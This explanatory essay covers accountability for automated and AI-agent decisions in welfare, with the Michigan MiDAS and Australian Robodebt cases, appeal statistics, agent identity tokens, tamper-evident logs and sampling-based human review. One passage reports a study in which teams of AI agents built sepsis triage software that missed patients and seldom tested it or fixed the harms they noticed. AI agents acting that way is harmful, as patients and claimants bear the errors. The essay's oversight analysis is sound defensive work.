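Two government programs show what can happen when an institution skips human review and leaves the people it accuses to correct its mistakes. Neither program was an AI agent, and both applied fairly simple rules, so the problems did not come from a model that nobody could understand.

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It compared what claimants and employers had reported and treated many discrepancies as signs of fraud. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who had worked for a few weeks and then claimed benefits appeared to have done both at once.

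The system then sent the person a short questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. It included a question about whether they had intentionally provided false information. If the person didn't answer within about ten days, the system could automatically record a finding of fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus penalties of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

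The state later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Human involvement may have helped, but the staff may also have handled different sorts of cases, so the comparison doesn't measure how much difference they made. Their error rate was still high, at 44%. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the victims could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

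Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran nationally from 2016, made a similar mistake with income. The welfare agency took a person's annual earnings from the tax office and, if the person did not supply better information, divided them evenly among the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would average A$500 a fortnight. The agency would conclude that the person had hidden that amount every fortnight while on benefits, although they had honestly reported earning nothing.

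Before Robodebt, staff usually investigated such a discrepancy and asked the employer for records if necessary. Under the scheme, the agency asked the person to explain it, which could mean finding payslips from several years earlier. Anyone who had lost them, or had never seen the letter, could end up with a debt based on the average.

In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in court that a debt of this kind was unlawful. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Some of them may have been overpaid, but an average could not show it. A royal commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, on top of an earlier settlement of A$112 million.

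A government that accuses someone of fraud or demands a debt should normally have to show that the claim is true. The agencies in Michigan and Australia shifted this burden of proof to the individual, because they could treat a suspicious number as proof unless the person disproved it. The person had to find the evidence, even though the agencies had better access to it and more staff to look for it. An AI agent that asks for an explanation in a friendly chat would repeat this mistake if the office treats an unanswered message as an admission.

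Individual appeals did not stop Robodebt quickly either. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal his ruling, and decisions at his level were not public. The person who brought the case won, but the agency kept using averages against others for more than two and a half years. An appeal system can correct individual cases without fixing the underlying fault, unless somebody is required to look for other people with the same problem.

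Automation can also spare people from having to prove that they qualify for benefits. Economy for Everyone describes how US states renewed Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, after a pandemic-era ban on removals ended. About 61% of renewals were automatic because states could confirm from existing records that the person still qualified. But of the 25 million people who lost coverage, 69% lost it for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form, without the state ever establishing that they were ineligible. Automation's part in those losses varied by state, and staff shortages played a large role.

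### What a reversal rate leaves out

Medicare Advantage insurers often require approval before they will pay for treatment. Economy for Everyone cites figures from KFF, a US health research organisation, showing that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed. Most refusals went unchallenged, so appeals reversed about 9% of the total.

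Even if four in five appealed refusals are reversed, the share of all refusals that are wrong remains unknown. The families suing UnitedHealth alleged that nH Predict had a 90% error rate, on the grounds that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. But they also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If the reversal and appeal rates are both right, successful appeals account for roughly two denials in every thousand, and the other 998 might contain hundreds of mistakes or hardly any.

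A random sample gives a more direct estimate of how often refusals are wrong. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of refusals made by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers in one week of June 2019. Doctors and coding experts examined a sample and found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules, which is a serious error rate but far below 80%.

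The comparison isn't exact, because the figures come from different years. An appeal can also succeed because a doctor sends a missing test result, even though the insurer applied the rules correctly to the documents it had.

The reversal rate can be misleading. In an invented example, a benefits agency makes 10,000 denials, and 800 of them are wrong. Of the people wrongly denied, 10% (80) appeal, and 80% of those (64) win. The other 736 mistakes stand, 720 because the person never appealed and 16 because the appeal failed.

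The reversal rate depends on how many of the other 9,200 people also appeal. In this table they all lose, because the agency was right to deny them:

| Correctly denied people who appeal | Total appeals | Successful appeals | Reversal rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 64 | 80% | 8% |
| 92 (1%) | 172 | 64 | 37% | 8% |
| 920 (10%) | 1,000 | 64 | 6.4% | 8% |

The agency makes the same mistakes in every row. The reversal rate may be high because the people who appeal are those with strong cases, perhaps after a doctor or lawyer has told them they will win. It may be low only because the agency has made it easy for everyone to appeal. If the appeal decisions are correct, at least 64 of the 10,000 denials were wrong, but the agency can't infer much about the 9,920 people in the first row who didn't appeal.

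To find out, it could ask independent staff to recheck a random sample of 400 of those unchallenged denials. They would expect to find about 29 mistakes, or 7%, with a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points.

The example also suggests where effort would do the most good. If every wrongly denied person who appealed had won, the agency would have corrected only 16 more mistakes. If twice as many wrongly denied people had appealed and won at the same rate, it would have corrected another 64. An official who caught a quarter of the wrong denials beforehand would have prevented 200.

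A good appeal brings in evidence the agent never had. When the claimant says that her pain clinic closed, an official could confirm it with a phone call, without having to predict better than the agent. Appeals are riskier when a person second-guesses the result from the same file. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* warns that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. If officials wrongly granted 5% of the 920 hopeless appeals in the last row, they would make 46 new mistakes while correcting 64 old ones.

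### People affected by somebody else's agent

A claimant can't appeal an action she can't identify. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined whether public accounts of AI agents describe a way to challenge what an agent does. They recorded which safeguards each of 63 documents clearly described. Of these, 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources, such as technical guides and governance frameworks.

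| Feature | Documents that clearly described it |
|---|---|
| The tools the agent can use | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
| Effects on people other than the user | 30 |
| A pause before a consequential action | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the harm | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge the action and get it reviewed | 1 |

Nearly half of the documents mentioned that agents affect other people, but few of these described how those people would be notified or could object. Only one document, Alfrink and colleagues' work on contestable AI, clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it does not describe a working agent.

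The numbers come from documents that Shi and DiFranzo chose for their technical detail, not from a survey of agents in use. A single person did the main classification, and a product may have safeguards that its public documents don't mention. Researchers writing about what an agent can do also have little reason to describe a complaints department. Still, the result suggests that an office choosing an agent will have to ask about appeals itself.

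Some features that look like repair do not help the affected person. For example, an agent may retry if a dismissal letter fails to send, which makes it more reliable for the employer. Shi and DiFranzo would not count this as recovery, because it does not help a worker who should never have received the letter. They suggest giving each consequential action a reference number that the affected person can quote, linked to the record of what the agent did and to someone who can review it. The worker could then dispute the specific decision without having access to the employer's software or even knowing that an agent was involved.

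### Acting before or after the appeal

An institution can let an agent's decision take effect at once and correct it if the person wins an appeal, or wait until the appeal is over. *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires US welfare agencies to hold a hearing before they stop payments. Elsewhere the choice often depends on cost and habit, but it should depend mainly on whether the institution can repair the harm from a mistaken decision.

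Back payments of a wrongly denied benefit can't undo an eviction. A patient who wins an appeal over nursing home care may recover the cost and still have missed weeks of rehabilitation. A dismissed worker may find that someone else has the job. British employment tribunals can order an employer to take a worker back, but they rarely do.

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. They also warn against asking people to approve everything, because constant requests encourage careless approval. An agent could collect payslips and draft a letter without asking for approval, and ask only before ending benefit payments.

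Waiting can also lose money. The office keeps paying ineligible people, as the Supreme Court noted in *Mathews*, and a bank that lets a suspected fraudster use an account for another month may be unable to recover what the fraudster takes. A smaller immediate step can often be enough. The bank could hold the suspicious transfer while letting the customer receive wages and pay rent. An employer worried about theft could suspend the worker on full pay for a week.

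Pausing a decision during an appeal also has to be safe for the person appealing. In Medicaid and the US food assistance program, people who request a hearing soon enough can usually keep their benefits while they wait, but they may have to repay them if they lose. An eligible person with no savings might reasonably decide not to take that risk. The office could reduce the risk by seeking repayment only from people who appealed dishonestly, though this would cost some public money.

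In the invented example, pausing a denial only when the person appeals would have protected 80 of the 800 people wrongly denied. The other 720 would have lost their payments when the deadline passed. Some may not have opened the letter, and others may have been too ill to answer it or assumed the agency was right. Before acting on an unanswered notice, the agency should have an official read the file and try to phone the person, because nobody else is likely to look at the case again.

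## How to trace an agent's action back to a named person

When a claimant phones to ask why her benefit has stopped, the official who reopens her case first needs to find out which AI agent stopped it, who had allowed the agent to stop payments, and what the agent had read. An agent is harder to identify than a caseworker who initials a file, because it may run for only a few minutes, alongside hundreds of copies of itself. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) points out that people can copy, replace or reconfigure agents, and concludes that accountability has to rest on identifiable people or organisations, supported by records of what the agents did and which models they used.

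### An identity for each agent

A model's name does not identify the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of two agents that start from the same release and so share the same hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If a benefits office runs 200 copies of one agent, the model's hash matches all of them.

Alan Chan and various co-authors have proposed identifiers for agents in several papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes a unique identifier that links an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggests that it may be appropriate to attach the user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as critical infrastructure. Stopping somebody's income seems serious enough to qualify. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that identifiers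 would let people act against the particular agent causing harm. For example, a benefits office could switch off the one copy of an agent that had loaded an outdated rulebook, then find every case it had handled.

Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, has turned similar ideas into guidance. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* recommends a central register in which each agent has its own verifiable identity. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates the framework to January 2026 and its update to May. An institution that follows the framework may tie an agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A department or supervising agent would not give the claimant anyone to phone, so for adverse decisions the register should also name an employee who can restore her payments.

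### A signed grant of authority

An identity shows which agent acted, but not whether anyone had allowed it to. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to check this with tokens, which are small digital files that software can verify. Suppose Maria Lopez, a benefits official, wants an agent to review disability claims:

1. Lopez logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who people are. It issues a token that identifies her.
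2. She registers the agent, which gets a token with its own identifier and details such as its known limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to revoke it.
4. When the agent tries to stop a payment, the payment system checks the signature, the expiry date and the limits before it obeys.

Lopez signs with a secret digital key, so changing the token would invalidate her signature. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let a calendar app read someone's flight bookings.

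South and colleagues recommend setting strict limits on the resources an agent can use, such as files and databases, because ordinary software can enforce them. They consider instructions in plain language too ambiguous to rely on alone. For example, a payment system can restrict an agent to disability claims until 30 June, but it can't check whether a claimant has really recovered. Such limits can therefore reduce the damage a bad agent does without improving its decisions.

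IMDA describes a payroll agent that works under limits of this kind. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits and logs the attempt.

An institution could also misuse a grant to disown a decision. If Lopez's grant expired on Friday and the agent stopped a benefit on Saturday, the office might argue that the agent had acted without authority. But under the doctrine of apparent authority, part of the law on people who act for others, an organisation can be responsible for acts that a reasonable outsider would think it had authorised. South and colleagues expect verifiable grants to reduce the need for this doctrine. That makes sense between two companies whose software can check the grants, but a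 claimant who receives a letter can't, so the office should stand by what the letter says.

### When one agent calls another

The review agent might ask a second agent to read the claimant's medical file. The second agent needs less authority, so it should get a narrower grant, perhaps to read one person's medical documents for an hour, with no access to payments. In an example from South and colleagues, a project management agent called Alice asks an accounting agent called Bob for financial data. Bob replies with a precise version of its permissions, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. Alice or the user approves this, and the system logs it. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than they have themselves.

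According to *AI Identity* (2026), when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, no production-ready standard lets every system in the chain verify that the authority came from the original human. OAuth 2.0 assumes that a person is present to consent and that there is only one handover. If an office uses it unchanged, the agent may replay the official's own token. The log would then record that Lopez stopped a payment at two in the morning, even though she was asleep.

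NIST, the US standards agency, is still working out how to trace agents' actions to people. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how organisations could tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation and keep tamper-proof logs. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The planned project would start with agents inside an organisation, where tracing is easiest.

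### A log that exposes tampering

An administrator can edit an ordinary log. To make changes detectable, the software can include in each new entry a hash of the previous one. If someone later changes "no official read this file" to "Lopez read this file", that entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. An administrator could still recalculate every later hash, so the office should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as its auditor. Under a draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, independent witnesses countersign a code that summarises the whole log. Microsoft's draft *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* also uses linked hashes. These methods expose later changes, but not entries that were false when the software wrote them.

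In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore and several financial firms proposed making the record before the agent acts. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the software first confirms which agent is making the request and checks the proposed action against the institution's rules. It can then refuse the action, send it to a person, let it proceed or just observe it, and it logs the result. This makes it harder to make up a reason afterwards. But the record includes the agent's stated reason for acting, which may not be the real one. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) also notes that the proposal is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, so it binds nobody.

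From December 2027, *Article 12* of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems, including those that decide on public benefits, to be able to record events automatically. Institutions that use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*. Six months is short for adverse decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme asked people about earnings from several years earlier, and an office that had deleted its logs could not explain a debt that old. The Act also requires institutions to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But only the logs for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, must name the people who verified a result, so a benefits office could comply without recording who, if anyone, had read the claimant's file.

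### The record of one stopped benefit

A technical log of one claim may contain hundreds of entries, such as each document the agent opened. A decision record selects what a claimant, an official or a judge would need. Here is an adequate record for a version of the clinic case in which the agent gave notice first:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Claim 4471: disability benefit stops on 1 June |
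| Legal basis | Disability Benefit Act, section 14: the benefit ends when the claimant can do suitable work |
| Legal authority | Section 3 gives the power to the agency's director, who authorised Maria Lopez in writing on 12 January |
| Rule applied | Review manual, version 8, paragraph 22: the end of treatment may indicate improvement |
| Agent | Review agent 0417, with its model version and instructions, version 31 |
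| Grant | Lopez signed it on 1 April. Until 30 June, the agent may stop disability payments after 14 days' notice |
| Other agents | Records agent 0932 had read-only access to this medical file for one hour |
| Evidence used | Doctor's note of 3 March and claimant's form of 10 February, with a hash of each |
| Evidence missing | Why the claimant left the clinic. Nobody asked |
| Finding | She no longer attends the pain clinic, so her pain has improved, so she can do seated work |
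| Automatic checks | The quoted passage exists. The agent proposed one reason, and the software accepted it |
| Human review before the stop | None |
| Notice | The agent sent it on 6 May, with the finding, the evidence and a deadline of 20 May. Full text attached |
| Objection | None by 20 May. The claimant phoned on 4 June and explained that the clinic had closed |
| Correction | Lopez restored the payments and paid the arrears on 5 June. She ordered a search for other stops under paragraph 22 |

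The field for missing evidence is easy to leave out, because a log records what an agent did, not what it failed to do. In this case, that field identifies the mistake. The field for human review must also allow "none", because staff will probably enter Lopez's name if the software requires one.

The last entry may help people who never complained, because the office can search records in this form for every stop that relied on the same paragraph and the same inference. Individual appeals against Robodebt failed to help such people.

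### What Lopez's signature proves

Every link in this record is valid, yet nobody judged the case before the payments stopped. Lopez had the authority to end the benefit, but she neither knew nor weighed the grounds for ending it, so she was not the author of the decision. Her signature proves that she allowed an agent to stop payments of a certain kind for three months. The notices that cancelled the US humanities grants carried Michael McDonald's name with his permission. A digital signature would have made that permission easier to prove, but he would have been no more involved in choosing the grants.

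The signed grant also can't prove that Lopez had the legal power to give it. A payment system accepts her token because an administrator gave her account certain rights, possibly by mistake. The record therefore needs the separate entry that traces her authority back to the statute.

The record also cannot prove that the clinic note was the real reason for the decision. But it preserves the file, the instructions and the model version, which an auditor needs to change one fact and run the case again.

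### One official and 40,000 decisions

Suppose Lopez answers for 40,000 decisions a month. If she spent all 160 of her working hours reviewing them, she could give each one 14 seconds. Reading every file at 20 minutes each would take more than 80 full-time officials, so she reads a random sample.

If 2% of the decisions are wrong, each file has a 98% chance of being right, and the chance that *n* random files contain no error is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, Lopez has to bring that figure down to 5%:

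*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

She therefore has to read 149 files. But she will not recognise every error, since a misleading summary can fool a careful reader too. If she notices only 60% of them, the share of files in which she would find an error falls from 2% to 1.2%:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.988) ≈ 248.1

Now she needs 249 files, which would take her about 83 hours, or half the month. She would expect about five of them to be wrong and would notice about three.

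That is a reasonable way to discover that the agent has a problem. It helps a particular claimant much less, because their file has only about a 1 in 160 chance of being in the sample. Of the 800 wrong decisions that month, about 795 would be in files Lopez never opened. She can't be the author of those decisions, because she doesn't know their grounds. But she is the author of the decision about whether to let the agent continue after she has seen the sample, and she should have to answer for it to everyone it affects.

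A clean sample would not prove much either. If Lopez found no errors in 249 files, she could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 2%, but a rate of 1% would still mean 400 wrong decisions a month. If closed clinics caused 40 wrong decisions a month, or 0.1% of the total, she would need to read 2,995 files to have a 95% chance of finding one, even if she recognised every error. Once a claimant had complained, searching the records for a suspicious inference would be far quicker.

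Lopez also has to deal with the complaints. If 1,000 people object each month and each objection takes half an hour, that is 500 hours of work, enough for three full-time officials. If the office puts her name and number on 40,000 notices without giving her any staff, many claimants who call will reach only her voicemail.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

The agency might use more agents to check the files Lopez can't read. But *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found in November that agents in a team can check less than one agent working alone. In one experiment, agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour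 safety. Either one agent wrote all the software, or a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

The teams' software caught fewer cases. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 for two others, and at most about 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So an agency can't assume that a team will be safe just because the same model did well alone, or in a team on another task.

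The transcripts suggest that the sepsis teams did worse than the single agent because they were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix the harm when they did notice. Agents in the teams tended to keep to their assigned part of the work. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for about 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker for the news task.

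Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. On the sepsis task, telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either. Appointing one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, helped with three of the five models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification.

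A benefits office could have the same trouble if one agent summarises the medical notes, another applies the rule and a third writes the letter. Each may do its part correctly while none asks why the claimant left the clinic. The office could reasonably give one agent the job of checking the whole case and the power to halt it. However, Srinivasan and colleagues tested five models, all of them Claude, and used one of these, Sonnet 4.6, to label the transcripts. Their safety lead was also an agent, so the study does not show that naming a human official has the same effect.

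### Privacy, surveillance and blame

A good decision record is also a detailed file on the claimant. If an office copies medical notes into a log that nobody can alter, a mistaken diagnosis may stay there permanently. The office could instead keep the documents in the case file, where staff can correct them, and store only their hashes in the log. But a hash can't show what a deleted document contained, so the office has to keep the evidence at least until the appeal deadline has passed.

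The identity system also creates risks. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider could track a person's agents across services and build a profile. They suggest alternatives that let people share only the details each service needs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

Tracing also records how staff review the agent's decisions. IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take, and use data analysis to find "outlier" humans whose decisions differ from the norm. This could catch a reviewer who approves everything in two seconds, but it could also single out the only caseworker who reads the medical notes and therefore overturns far more of the agent's refusals than anyone else. Staff who know about the tracking can also appear careful by leaving each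 file open for three minutes and rejecting a few decisions at random. Planting known errors would be a better test, and the office should use the results to improve training and workloads before it uses them to discipline anyone.

The most serious danger is that managers choose whose name goes in the record. Suppose they have a new caseworker sign the agent's authorization each month. The caseworker did not choose the agent, can't change its instructions and has no time to read the files. If the agent wrongly stops someone's benefits and that person is evicted as a result, the log will trace the decision straight to the caseworker, with their digital signature as evidence. The caseworker is then in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

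To prevent this, the office should allow someone to sign the grant only if they can change the agent's instructions, suspend it and restore payments. The record should also name whoever approved the agent's use and decided how many cases each official handles. IMDA likewise gives leaders, not front-line users, responsibility for deciding what agents may be used for. Employees who think a grant is too broad should be able to refuse to sign it and enter their objection in the same log, where a manager can't quietly delete it.
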